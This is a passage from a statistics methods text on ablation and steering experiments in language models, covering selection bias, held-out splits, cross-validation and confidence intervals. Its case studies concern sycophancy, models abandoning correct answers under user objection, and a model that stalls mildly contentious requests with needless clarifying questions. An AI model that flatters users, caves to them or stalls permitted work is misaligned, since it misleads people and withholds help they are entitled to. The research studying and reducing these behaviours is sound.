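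Vul and colleagues found the same mistake in a study of jealousy. The researchers reported that activity in one brain region had a correlation of 0.88 with jealousy in men and −0.03 in women. They had chosen the location because the correlation was high in men, so the selection could inflate only the men's figure. Pure noise could have produced a similar difference.

Apart from noise, the comparison is also unfair because the control may have a different best setting. Cui and colleagues' random weight edits, for example, might have had a larger effect at a strength other than the one tuned for the targeted edits.

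The remedy is to run each random control over the same grid and record its maximum. The researcher draws a set of random directions, measures their effect at every setting, and keeps the largest result. Repeating this for R independent draws gives R maxima to compare with the target's maximum. If b of them are at least as large as the target's, the p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (R + 1)

Running the same sweep on randomly drawn sets of directions gives a p-value, which estimates how often a random set would do as well as the target after the same search. The smallest possible p-value is 5% with 19 random sets and 1% with 99.

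Suppose the target's best effect across the 12 settings is 12 points. For a setting fixed in advance, this would be 2.4 standard errors above zero, and noise alone would produce a result that large in only 0.8% of experiments. With 12 independent settings, the chance that noise alone produces at least one such result is about 9%. If random directions have no true effect, about nine of 99 control maxima should therefore reach 12 points, giving a p-value of about 10%, which is weak evidence that the target has an effect.

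Kriegeskorte and colleagues used a similar method to decide when a cluster of active voxels was too large to be a coincidence. They simulated 1,000 brain scans with no effect, found the largest cluster in each, and set their threshold from those maxima.

For the comparison to be fair, everything except the directions has to stay the same:

- The control needs the same prompts as the target, and the same number of them, because fewer prompts would make its maximum noisier and therefore larger.
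- Each draw should keep its directions as k increases, adding new ones to those already removed, as the target does. Drawing new directions at every setting would make the results less correlated and raise the control's maximum.
- If the researcher chose the target's setting under a cap on general damage, each control needs the same cap.

Raw maxima can still mislead when strong settings damage the model. In the invented sweep, both the target and the control had their largest drops at k = 32, so comparing their maxima would mostly compare results from the settings that do the most general damage. A better score takes the drop at each setting, subtracts the average control drop at that setting, and divides the difference by the standard deviation across control draws. The researcher calculates this score for the target and for every random draw, using the other draws as controls for each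 draw, and then takes the maximum of each across settings. This keeps settings with large or erratic general damage from dominating the result.

Running the controls this way takes a lot of compute. With 12 settings and 100 prompts, 19 draws require 22,800 responses, compared with 1,200 for the target. The method also doesn't make a weak control stronger, so a sweep in a wide model still needs a control that removes directions the model uses.

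Subtracting the average control maximum from the target's maximum can give too small an estimate of the effect. Suppose the target has a true effect of 30 points at one setting and almost none elsewhere. Its maximum averages about 30, because noise rarely changes which setting scores highest. A control with no true effect has an average maximum of 8.1 points, so the subtraction gives an estimate of about 22. The matched sweep tests whether the target beats random directions, but an unbiased estimate of the effect requires held-out data.

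## What has to be held out: prompts, concepts and the directions themselves

An ablation study uses data to find the directions, choose the setting and measure the effect. The estimate of the effect is unbiased only if the data used to measure it had no influence on the other two steps. Keeping the prompts separate is often not enough, because different prompts can share a question, a template or a concept.

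### How information leaks between the three uses

Measuring the effect on the same examples that produced the direction makes the direction look more important than it is. A difference of means captures the concept, along with anything else that happened to differ between the two groups of examples. Suppose a researcher computes it from 100 examples per group in a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, where the groups do not really differ and each dimension contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The expected squared length of the difference is 4,096 × 2/100, or about 82, so its length is about 9. On those examples, the groups' averages are about 9 standard deviations apart along the direction, and removing it closes the gap completely. New examples have no such gap. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, so the false gap would be smaller, for example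 about 1.4 standard deviations if the noise were spread evenly over 100 dimensions.

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, saw a similar loss when they selected single neurons that respond to a concept. In one model, these neurons separated the concept from other text by about 6 standard deviations on the data used to select them, but only about 2 on new data. For several concepts, the separation on new data was lower than the level they found for made-up concepts.

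If the setting is chosen on the same examples that produced the directions, the sweep favours too large a k, because each additional direction may fit quirks of those examples. Fresh data still gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen setting's effect, but another setting may have been better.

The remaining overlap, between choosing the setting and measuring its effect, produces the selection bias described in the previous section.

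Cross-validation prevents these leaks only if it covers every step. A researcher who finds directions on all the prompts and cross-validates only the choice of k repeats the mistake in Kriegeskorte and colleagues' brain-scan example, which made the selection before splitting the data.

### When different prompts share a question

Suppose a test has 300 questions, each shown with its two answers in both orders, making 600 prompts. If a researcher randomly splits the prompts into equal selection and test sets, about half of the test prompts will have their reordered version in the selection set. With ten wordings per question, 99.8% of the questions would appear in both sets.

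The shared questions carry selection bias into the test half. If a setting ranked first because it happened to do well on these questions, it will also do well on new wordings of them. Suppose the choice of questions accounts for 60% of the noise variance in the measured effects, and the wording accounts for the rest. If the settings have equal true effects and every question appears in both halves, about 60% of the selection bias remains. In the earlier example, with 12 independent settings and 100 prompts, the bias was 8.1 points, so the test-half estimate would still be about 4.9 points too high.

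The researcher should therefore keep all wordings and answer orders of a question in the same part of the data. Questions about the same passage should also stay together, as should translations of the same problem.

### Matching the split to the claim

The right unit to split depends on where the researcher claims the effect will hold.

| The effect should hold for | Keep each of these in one part of the data |
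|---|---|
| New wordings of known questions | Wordings |
| New questions | Questions, with all their versions |
| New concepts | Concepts, with any matched partner |
| New corpora | Whole datasets |
| New models | Models |

Results on new prompts can be a poor guide to results on new concepts. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports steering scores for both, on a scale from 0 to 2. HyperSteer is a network that produces a steering vector from a written description of a concept. FLAS, the paper's own method, moves the activation in several learned steps. Prompting means asking the model to include the concept.

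| Model and method | New prompts, concepts seen in training | New prompts, new concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 |
| Gemma-2-2B, HyperSteer | 0.742 | 0.608 |
| Gemma-2-2B, FLAS | 1.025 | 1.015 |
| Gemma-2-9B, prompting | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| Gemma-2-9B, HyperSteer | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| Gemma-2-9B, FLAS | 1.185 | 1.113 |

HyperSteer did slightly better than prompting on concepts it was trained on. It scored about 0.15 lower than prompting on new concepts in both models, even though the new concepts were apparently no harder, judging by the prompting scores. A test that held out only prompts would have missed this gap.

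Jin and colleagues also used the new concepts to compare 14 variations of FLAS, so those concepts were no longer fully held out. They still reported the default version's score of 1.015 as their main result for Gemma-2-2B, although a variation that steered at an earlier layer scored 1.044. This avoids the bias of reporting the best of the 15 versions.

Researchers can also hold out layers and corpora. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched sparse autoencoder features to topics using posts from eleven online forums. They tuned the matching procedure at one layer on seven of the forums, and held out another layer and the other four forums. Results varied somewhat between forums but were mostly similar.

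A setting chosen on one model may even have the wrong sign for another. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria et al., 2026) tested whether vectors for general roles could reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user's stated opinion. The Scientist and Contrarian vectors reduced it in both models tested, but Gemma 2 27B had to be steered towards the role and Qwen 3 32B away from it. A claim about models in general therefore needs to be tested on models that were not used to choose the setting.

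### A three-way split

The simplest design gives each purpose its own data. With 400 questions, a researcher might proceed as follows:

1. Assign 200 questions to finding directions, 100 to choosing the setting and 100 to measuring the effect, keeping all versions of a question together.
2. Compute the directions from the 200 questions and fix them.
3. Run the whole sweep on the next 100 questions, apply the selection rule and record the chosen setting.
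4. Run the unedited model, the ablation at the chosen setting and its controls on the last 100 questions.

The result is an unbiased estimate of the effect of one setting with one set of directions. A researcher needs this estimate to support a claim such as "removing these four directions lowers accuracy by 26 points".

The last step only works once, because if the researcher goes back to try another layer after a disappointing result, the last 100 questions become selection data.

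Finding directions usually requires only activations, so the examples used to find them can come from a different dataset than the test questions. Kelkar and colleagues computed their comparison vector, a difference of means for sycophancy, from about 2,000 pairs of answers to survey questions, then measured its effect on philosophy questions. Using a separate dataset leaves more test questions for choosing the ablation strength and measuring its effect, and shows whether the direction works outside the dataset it came from.

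### Swapping the halves

A three-way split leaves much of the data out of the measurement. In a two-way swap, the researcher finds the directions on separate data and divides the remaining questions into halves A and B. They choose a setting on A and measure it on B, then choose on B and measure on A, and average the two results. This uses every question in A and B for measurement, but never to measure a setting that the question helped to choose.

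Averaging the results from the two halves estimates the average result of applying the selection rule to half the data. If the halves yield different settings, this average does not describe either setting.

When both halves choose the same setting, the swapped estimate can overstate that setting's effect, because the agreement is partly due to noise. In the earlier example, two settings both had a true effect of 10 points, and noise raised or lowered each measurement by 5. Suppose this happens independently in each half, and the researcher breaks ties at random. When the halves agree, the swapped estimate averages 12.5 points, because noise probably raised the chosen setting's measurement in both. When they disagree, it averages 7.5. The two cases are equally likely, so the overall average is the correct 10 points. A researcher who keeps trying new splits until the halves agree brings back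 the full selection bias of 2.5 points. If one setting is clearly the best, the halves almost always agree and this bias disappears.

### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation extends the swap to more folds and repeats every step of the selection in each one. With 200 questions in five folds of 40, the researcher does the following:

1. Set aside one fold.
2. Use the other 160 questions to find the directions and choose the setting, for example with 100 questions for finding and 60 for choosing, or with a second cross-validation inside the 160.
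3. Measure the effect of the chosen setting on the 40 questions set aside.
4. Repeat for each fold and average the five results.

Suppose the folds choose k = 4, 8, 4, 4 and 8, and the measured effects are 24, 30, 22, 27 and 27 points. The average, 26 points, estimates the average effect of the whole procedure when run on 160 questions, not the effect of removing four or eight directions. If the researcher then runs the procedure on all 200 questions and gets k = 4, the 26 points describe the procedure that chose this setting.

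Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, showed why the selection has to happen inside each fold. They generated datasets of 40 samples with 6,000 random features and two classes that did not differ, so the true error rate was 50%. They tuned two kinds of classifier and recorded the lowest cross-validated error, which was below 30% in 18.5% of datasets for one classifier and in 38% of datasets for the other. On independent data, both classifiers did no better than chance. Repeating the tuning within each fold of an outer cross-validation almost eliminated the bias.

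Krstajic, Buturovic and colleagues (2014), in *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, stress that the estimate depends on the grid, the number of folds and the number of repetitions. They found that a different random division into folds could change the result considerably, so they repeated nested cross-validation 50 times and reported the mean, minimum and maximum. Repetition reduces the effect of an unlucky division but adds no new examples.

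Even without tuning, cross-validation evaluates a training procedure more than the particular model it produces. *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (2023) defines the target of cross-validation as the average performance of models trained on all possible datasets of a given size. In *Cross-validation* (2021), Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani proved that, for ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the fitted model's true error, given the input features. The estimate therefore cannot show whether that model is better or worse than average.

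Bates and colleagues also use the name "nested cross-validation" for a different method that estimates how uncertain a cross-validation result is. They developed it because the folds share training data, which makes the usual confidence intervals too narrow. In one simulation, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time.

If the directions come from separate data, the researcher can run all 24 settings on the 200 prompts once, save the 4,800 results, and divide them into folds in as many ways as needed. But finding new directions in each fold requires new ablations. In the design above, each fold needs 24 × 60 responses to choose a setting and 40 to measure that setting's effect, which makes 7,400 over five folds, plus the controls.

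### The cost of splitting

Measuring the effect on half as many prompts multiplies the standard error by √2, or about 1.41. In the earlier example, 200 prompts gave a standard error of 3.5 points. With 100 prompts it would be 5.0, and with 50 it would be 7.1.

Choosing the setting also becomes less reliable with fewer prompts. If two settings differ by 5 points and their noise is independent, the researcher chooses the worse one about 16% of the time with 200 prompts and about 24% of the time with 100.

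Splitting the data therefore removes bias but does not always bring the estimate closer to the truth. The table compares three ways of using 200 prompts when 12 settings have the same true effect and the correlation between their noise is 0.8. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error, and all figures in the table are in percentage points.

| Use of the 200 prompts | Bias | Standard error | Typical error |
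|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and measure on all 200 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| Choose on 100, measure on the other 100 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Swap the halves and average | 0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

A single split has the largest typical error here. With independent noise, reusing all the prompts has the largest, at 6.1 points, compared with 5.0 for the split and 3.9 for the swap. Even when the single split is less accurate, its estimates are as likely to be too low as too high, so the errors cancel out across many studies. The swap is more accurate than the split in both cases, but a researcher who wants to describe one particular setting still needs the split.

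### Choosing a strength for each concept

In *AxBench*, a steering benchmark, Wu and colleagues used separate data to compute directions, choose steering strengths and report results. For each of 500 concepts, they computed directions from 144 synthetic examples and drew ten instructions from an existing test set. They generated responses to every instruction at 14 strengths, and a language model graded whether each response included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. For each concept and method, they chose the strength with the best overall score on five of the instructions and reported its score on the other five.

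The benchmark's average scores estimate how well each method does with only five instructions per concept for choosing a strength. If scores vary between instructions with a standard deviation of 0.5, an average of five has a standard error of 0.22. That is almost as large as the average score for steering with a difference of means, 0.239, so chance probably decided many of the choices. Held-out scoring prevents this from inflating the results, but poor choices still lower them. Prompting has no strength to choose, so it is unaffected. The benchmark may therefore understate what steering can do at a well-chosen strength, although this is unlikely to explain the whole gap to prompting, which averaged 0.894.

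Jørgensen and Hansen used more data to choose each strength. For each feature, they generated responses to 20 instructions at 20 strengths. They chose the strength on 15 instructions, scored it on the other five, rotated the groups and repeated the process with ten different divisions. Wu and colleagues state that they chose the strength separately for each concept in *AxBench*, although Jørgensen and Hansen describe *AxBench* as using one strength for all features and present their own choice of a strength for each feature as an improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen's higher scores must therefore have another cause, such as their new way of matching features to concepts or the larger number of instructions.

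Both designs test new instructions for a known concept. To steer towards a new concept, a user would first have to generate and grade responses at many strengths. Jin and colleagues consider this a serious practical limitation and instead used a single strength for all concepts.

### Choosing the setting on other concepts

Wu, Zhao and Chen tested whether a setting chosen on some concepts works for others. Their study uses steering, but its design would also suit ablation. They used five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to examine the claim that larger models are easier to steer.

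They built a direction for each of 24 concepts, including cities, people, objects, animals and abstract ideas. They tested five edit strengths, from 0.25 to 4 times the activation's length, at each of three layers, 40%, 60% and 80% of the way through the model. They divided the concepts into four folds of six. For each fold, they chose the best of the 15 settings on the other 18 concepts and scored it on the six held out. They measured the effect as the increase in the log-probability of words for the concept, such as "Paris" and "Eiffel", relative to words for a matched control, such as Tokyo.

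A concept passed if its direction favoured the concept, the control's direction had the opposite effect, and random directions had neither effect. The researchers picked the fixed setting in the table by hand, at two-thirds of the model's depth and a strength of 1.

| Model | Concepts passing at the fixed setting | Concepts passing at the held-out setting | Average effect at the held-out setting |
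|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 50% | 71% | 9.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 88% | 100% | 17.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 25% | 79% | 6.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 79% | 13.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 25% | 75% | 13.1 |

At the fixed setting, steering seems to become less reliable in the larger models. When the setting is chosen on other concepts, most concepts pass in every model. The chosen layer was at 80% of the depth in all five models, which suggests that the fixed setting used too early a layer. The 80% layer was also the deepest in the grid, so a later one might have worked better.

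The two columns of pass rates are not directly comparable, as the researchers acknowledge. The fixed-setting rates are all multiples of one-eighth, which suggests that they come from an earlier set of eight concepts. If so, the difference between 50% and 25% is only two concepts, and some of the erratic pattern may be noise.

The average effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling of model size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to +0.73. The researchers read this as no detectable trend but warn that it does not show the trend is zero. They estimate that ruling out a slope of 0.3 would take three to four times as many concepts or models. They also note that the five models may differ in more than size because they come from separate training runs.

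The researchers calculated the interval by resampling concepts, so it shows how the slope might change with other concepts in the same five models, but not with other models. A slope of 0.31 means the effect rises by about 1.4 across the whole range of model sizes, while the effect in the 1.7B model is more than 10 above that in the 4B model. Fitting a straight line to the five averages in the table, treating the models as the sample, gives an interval of roughly −4 to +4 for the slope.

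A second analysis in the same paper, which varied the units of strength and the method of choosing the setting, also gives a wide range. For the same combination of scaled edits and held-out selection, the slope was 0.31, with an interval from −2.87 to +4.05. The paper attributes the extra width to using three test prompts per concept instead of six. Halving the number of prompts would normally widen an interval by at most about √2, but this one is eight times as wide, so something else probably contributed. The evidence is too weak to settle whether larger models are easier or harder to steer.

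The folds may also have leaked some information. The 24 concepts form 12 matched pairs, such as Paris and Tokyo, but the researchers describe splitting by concept rather than by pair. In a random split, an average of 78% of held-out concepts would have their partner among the 18 used to choose the setting. Averaging over 18 concepts probably limits the effect of this leak. A more serious problem is that the sentences used to find the directions share words with the test. The Paris direction comes partly from sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France", and the test counts words such as "Paris" and "France". The direction might therefore promote those words without representing the city. The researchers suggest building directions from sentences that leave out the name, and measuring the effect without relying on particular words.

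### Reusing questions across random splits

Kelkar and colleagues also studied steering, but held out questions instead of concepts. They used 300 philosophy questions in which the user states an opinion and the model chooses between two answers. They presented each question with its answers in both orders, because Gemma chose the answer labelled A 93% of the time. They put half of the questions in a tuning set and half in a test set, keeping both orders of each question in the same set.

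For each vector, they tried eight nonzero coefficients, four positive and four negative. They measured sycophancy as the log-probability of the answer that agreed with the user minus that of the other answer. On the tuning questions, they chose the coefficient that moved this score furthest in the expected direction from the average score for ten random vectors at the same coefficient. They did this with five random seeds, kept the coefficient they had chosen most often, and used it in tests with three seeds.

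The tuning and test questions were separate within each seed, but the final coefficient depended on all five tuning sets, and some questions in one seed's test set had been in another seed's tuning set. A reconstruction from the released code gives 19, 18 and 22 such questions among the 150 in each of the three test sets, so only 85–88% of the test questions were completely unseen. The overlap would have been much greater with five independent random halves, which leave only about 3% of the questions out of all five. Choosing one test set at the start and varying the seeds only within the remaining questions avoids the problem.

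Kelkar and colleagues have not measured how much the overlap affected their results, but the effect was probably small. If 15% of the test questions helped to choose the coefficient, the test average should contain at most about 15% of the selection bias. The three test sets also overlap with one another, because each has 150 questions and the pool has only 300. Significant results on all three seeds are therefore weaker evidence than three independent replications.

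The random vectors raise a larger doubt, because they also reduced sycophancy. In Gemma, steering towards Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge lowered the sycophancy score by 0.52 to 0.71, while the random vectors lowered it by 0.15 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15. In Qwen, the same roles lowered it by 1.70 to 2.27, and the random vectors by 0.76 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.91. The roles in Qwen were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random average, so much of their effect may come from disturbing the model in any direction. Testing on fresh questions would not solve this problem, because random vectors can reduce sycophancy on those too.

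Splitting the questions also doesn't protect against selecting which vectors to report. Kelkar and colleagues' headline result is that the three roles averaged 68% of the effect of the purpose-made sycophancy vector in Gemma and 98% in Qwen. They had also tested Scientist and Contrarian, but left them out of the average because their coefficients changed sign between models. Including them lowers the averages to 59% and 92%. The researchers report the omitted results in full and acknowledge that leaving them out limits any claim about critical roles in general. Testing such a claim would require choosing the rule for including roles first, then applying it to roles the researchers had not yet tried.

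## Uncertainty and reporting for a chosen setting

An effect measured on held-out data has no selection bias, but a different set of questions would give a somewhat different result. A 95% confidence interval describes this uncertainty. If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. In an ablation study, the usual interval accounts for the choice of test questions, but not for how researchers found the directions or chose the setting.

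### The same prompts with and without ablation

An ablation test can run every prompt on both the unedited and the ablated model. The researcher then counts how many outcomes changed in each direction. Comparing the models on the same prompts removes much of the noise that comes from some prompts being harder than others.

In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Ali Jalal-Kamali tested Llama-3.3-70B on 100 requests that mildly conflict with common values, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise. The model often "derailed", meaning it asked a clarifying question instead of answering. He fitted a derail direction on 50 of the requests, removed it while the model responded to the other 50, then swapped the halves. A panel of language models labelled the responses.

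In the first test half, derailments fell from 21 to 9, a drop of 24 percentage points. The reported counts imply the following pairs:

| | Derailed with ablation | Answered with ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Derailed without ablation | 7 | 14 |
| Answered without ablation | 2 | 27 |

Only 16 requests changed. If the ablation had no effect, each would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. The chance that at least 14 of the 16 would change in a given direction is then (120 + 16 + 1)/2¹⁶, or 0.0021. Doubling this to allow for a result in the opposite direction gives p = 0.004. This is the exact form of McNemar's test.

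The p-value does not show how large the effect might be. For that, let b be the number of requests that stopped derailing, c the number that started, and n the total. The standard error of the drop is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With b = 14, c = 2 and n = 50, the standard error is √13.12/50, or 7.2 points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives an approximate 95% interval of 10 to 38 points. Treating the two runs as unrelated groups of 50 would give a wider interval, 7 to 41 points.

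In the second half, derailments fell from 23 to 5. Eighteen requests stopped derailing and none started, a drop of 36 percentage points with an interval of about 23 to 49.

Removing a random direction had little effect on the number of derailments, though it changed the wording of 42 of the 50 responses in the first half and 44 of the 50 in the second. Derailments went from 21 to 19 in the first half, where four requests changed outcome, and stayed at 23 in the second, where none did. The formula gives a standard error of zero for the second half, which is too small. If the random ablation changed the outcome of 6% of all such requests, a sample of 50 would still contain no changes about 5% of the time.

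A significant effect for the target ablation and a non-significant one for the random control do not show how much the two effects differ. In the first half, 9 requests derailed under the target ablation and 19 under the random one, a gap of 20 points. The reported counts pair each ablation with the unedited model but don't pair the two ablations with each other. Treating the ablations as separate groups gives an interval of about 3 to 37 points for the gap, which is probably wider than a paired interval would be.

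### Why the two halves are not separate replications

Across both halves, derailments fell by 30 percentage points, from 44 to 14 of 100 requests. The interval would be 20 to 40 points if the two halves' results were independent, but they are not, because each request is used for both fitting and testing. An unusual request therefore affects both its own result and the direction tested on the other half.

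Jalal-Kamali also took the direction from layer 40 after measuring probe accuracy on all 100 requests, so the halves share that choice of layer. This probably made little difference, because accuracy was almost the same at every layer he tested from 36 to 76. Both halves also use the same model, collection of requests and judges, which is a more important limit. A replication would use new requests and repeat the choice of layer.

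### Resampling questions instead of responses

Many studies collect several responses to each question. In a study of capitulation, Aamir and Bin Adil raised four types of objection to each correct answer, such as saying that an expert disagreed. They mention five exchanges per question when describing their analysis, but the design and the reported totals imply four. On 150 held-out questions, Qwen2.5-7B reversed its answer in 17.8% of exchanges without ablation and 13.0% with it.

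These 600 exchanges are not 600 independent pieces of evidence. A model that is unsure of an answer may give way to all four objections, and an ablation that steadies it may change all four outcomes. Aamir and Bin Adil therefore used a bootstrap over questions, which works as follows:

1. Draw 150 questions at random from the original 150, allowing repeats.
2. For each question drawn, take all its exchanges from both runs.
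3. Calculate the difference in reversal rates.
4. Repeat many times, 2,000 in this study, and use the spread of the differences to form the interval.

This produced the interval of 1.2 to 8.3 points given earlier for the 4.8-point drop. Drawing individual exchanges instead would ignore the correlation between exchanges on the same question. If the changes within a question have an average correlation of ρ, the variance with four exchanges per question is 1 + 3ρ times what it would be if they were independent. At ρ = 0.3, the correct interval is 38% wider than one that assumes independence.

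As a negative control, Aamir and Bin Adil ablated a direction that had failed their quality check, which required an AUROC of at least 0.70. AUROC is the probability that a direction ranks a randomly chosen reversal above a randomly chosen case where the model did not reverse, so chance is 0.5.

| Model | AUROC | Questions | Change in reversal rate (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 150 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |
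| Qwen2.5-1.5B (rejected direction) | 0.632 | 97 | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 177 | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |

The paper concludes that ablating the rejected direction has no effect, but the interval for that effect includes a drop of 4.8 points. The two Qwen results differ by 2.7 points, with an approximate interval from −3 to 8, so the data can't distinguish them. The Llama result differs from the Qwen2.5-7B result by about 1 to 11 points. The rejected direction also comes from a different model, so ablating random or rejected directions in Qwen2.5-7B itself would test more directly whether the drop depends on the capitulation direction.

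### What conditioning on correct answers can distort

The ablation also affects the model's first answer, before the user objects. A model can abandon a correct answer only if it gave one first, so Aamir and Bin Adil compared only the questions that the model answered correctly in both runs. Every question goes through both runs, so the two sets of questions are identical.

If reversals are measured only on questions the ablated model first answers correctly, the ablation affects which questions are counted. Suppose the unedited model answers 200 questions correctly. On 160 of them its answers are stable, and the ablation has no effect on reversals. On the other 40 its answers are unstable, and the ablation lowers the reversal rate from 50% to 25%. The average drop across all 200 is 5 points. A stronger setting might have the same effect on every remaining question but also make the first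 answer wrong on 20 of the unstable ones. The average drop over the remaining 180 questions would then be only 2.8 points. In a sweep, the measured effect can therefore shrink as ablation strength increases, even though the effect on each remaining question has not changed.

The restriction also hides damage, because a question that the ablated model gets wrong on its first answer drops out of the comparison instead of counting against the ablation. Researchers should therefore report first-answer accuracy in both runs and the number of questions they dropped. They can also compare accuracy after the objection on every question that the unedited model initially answered correctly. To compare settings, they can use only the questions that the model initially answers correctly at every setting.

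### Four sources of uncertainty

The usual held-out interval leaves out some of the ways in which a repeated study could give a different answer:

| Source | Included in an interval from one held-out test? | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of test prompts | Yes | Resample questions |
| Random sampling of answers | Yes, if the model samples separately for each prompt | Generate several answers per prompt |
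| Fitted directions | No | Refit them and repeat the ablation |
| Chosen setting | No | Repeat the selection on other divisions of the data |

Generating more answers per prompt reduces only the sampling noise. Suppose the true effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.3, and sampling adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each prompt's measured effect. With 100 prompts and one answer each, the standard error is 5.8 points. Ten answers per prompt reduce it to 3.4, but adding more answers can't bring it below 3.0. Spreading the same 1,000 answers over 1,000 prompts reduces it to 1.8.

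The interval does not include variation from seeds that affect every prompt at once, such as the seed for dividing the data or training a probe, or from the numerical format. Both studies always chose the model's most likely token, which removes sampling noise, but 10 to 12% of outcome labels still changed when Aamir and Bin Adil switched from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic. Averages may be more stable than individual labels. In a steering test on Qwen3-32B, Wu and colleagues found an average effect of 4.9 with 16-bit arithmetic and 4.3 with 8-bit, with overlapping intervals. Grading also adds some noise. When Jalal-Kamali repeated a sample of judgments from his main evaluation with the same prompt, 96.3% of the labels stayed the same.

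#### How much the directions vary

Jalal-Kamali's two derail directions had a cosine of 0.82. If each is the direction that unlimited data would give plus an independent error, their cosine is roughly the square of each one's cosine with that ideal direction, which would make each one's cosine with the ideal about 0.91. Removing either estimate would then leave about 18% of the ideal component in place. This might explain some of the derailments that remained, although the model may also use other directions.

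He also tried ridge regression, which penalises large weights. The ridge directions separated the test requests about as well as the difference of means did, but the cosine between them was only 0.29. By the same calculation, removing one would leave 71% of the ideal component. A direction can therefore separate test data well without being stable. The ablation effects in the two halves were 24 and 36 points, a difference that the choice of requests could explain.

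The overlap between two k-dimensional subspaces can be measured by ‖U₁ᵀU₂‖²/k, the sum of all the squared dot products between their orthonormal basis vectors, divided by k. This is better than comparing directions one by one, which can mislead because different bases can describe the same subspace. The measure equals 1 for identical subspaces and averages k/d for random ones in a d-dimensional residual stream.

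A researcher can estimate how much the choice of training questions changes the ablation's effect on behaviour by refitting the directions on ten resamples of those questions and repeating the ablation at the chosen setting. With 100 test questions, this takes 1,000 responses. If the effects vary between refits with a standard deviation of 3 points and the test questions give a standard error of 4.8 points, the combined standard error is √(3² + 4.8²), or 5.7 points. This combined figure applies to claims about directions found by the method in general, while the 4.8-point standard error is enough for a claim about one published set of directions.

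#### How stable the chosen setting is

In the earlier invented sweep, the differences between target and control were 25, 27 and 28 points at k = 4, 8 and 16, with standard errors of about 4. Even if these were the true differences and the noise were independent, k = 16 would show the largest difference in only 47% of repeated experiments, while k = 8 would do so in 35% and k = 4 in 18%.

Repeated splitting can reveal this instability. The researcher divides the questions at random, finds the directions, chooses a setting and measures its effect, then repeats everything on perhaps 100 other random divisions. A setting chosen in 95 of them is a stable choice. If the choices are spread over k = 4, 8 and 16, the chosen k is a poor estimate of how many directions the model uses, even if the measured effects are similar.

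Every split reuses the same questions, so the spread of the 100 effects is not a confidence interval. To include all the sources of uncertainty, the researcher can draw bootstrap samples of the questions and run the entire procedure, including the split, on each sample. All copies of a question must stay in the same part of the split, or selection data will leak into the test data. As with nested cross-validation, the resulting interval describes the procedure rather than one fixed setting.

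### Simultaneous bands without held-out data

If there are too few questions to hold any out, or the researcher used all of them in the sweep, an ordinary 95% interval around the largest effect is too optimistic. Suppose m settings have the same true effect and independent noise. The interval misses that effect whenever the largest of the m noise values is more than 1.96 standard errors above zero, so it contains the effect with a probability of about 0.975ᵐ. This is 95% for two settings, 74% for 12 and 36% for 40.

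A simultaneous band widens all the intervals until they have a 95% chance of all being correct at once. Each interval becomes

xⱼ ± c × sⱼ

where xⱼ is the measured effect, sⱼ is its standard error and c is a multiplier larger than 1.96. For 12 settings, c is 2.86 with independent noise and about 2.55 if the noise has a correlation of 0.8. In the previous example of a 12-point peak with a standard error of 5, the ordinary interval runs from 2 to 22 points. The band gives −2 to 26 with independent noise and −1 to 25 with correlated noise.

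A researcher can find c for a real sweep by bootstrapping the questions. For each resample, they calculate how many standard errors each setting's effect moved from its original value, and record the largest move in either direction. The 95th percentile of these largest moves is c. Each resample uses the same questions at every setting to preserve the correlations between settings.

Because the band covers the whole curve, the interval at any point is valid however the researcher chose that point, even by eye. The interval is often wider than necessary, and it is still centred on the inflated peak, so it doesn't give a corrected estimate.

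Aamir and Bin Adil used a related correction when they searched individual attention heads for capitulation directions. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the best of 336 heads had an AUROC of 0.677, higher than the 0.632 they found in the residual stream. They shuffled the outcome labels within each question 200 times and recorded the highest AUROC of any head each time. The 95th percentile of these maxima was 0.678, so the best head narrowly missed significance at the 5% level.

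### Inference on winners

*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) presents estimates and confidence intervals for the option that performed best in a sample. Its conditional method calculates them given that this option won.

Suppose two settings have measured effects of 12 and 10 points, with independent noise and a standard error of 5 points each. The first setting was chosen only because its result was above 10, so given the runner-up's result, the winner's result follows a normal distribution with everything below 10 cut off. The estimate is the true effect that would make 12 the median of this truncated distribution, which is 4.7 points. If the runner-up had measured 2 points, the cut-off would hardly matter and the estimate would be 11.8.

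The same calculation at other percentiles gives a confidence interval:

| Method | Runner-up at 10 points | Runner-up at 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interval | 2 to 22 | 2 to 22 |
| Simultaneous band | 1 to 23 | 1 to 23 |
| Conditional | −35 to 21 | 0 to 22 |
| Hybrid | −3 to 21 | 0 to 22 |

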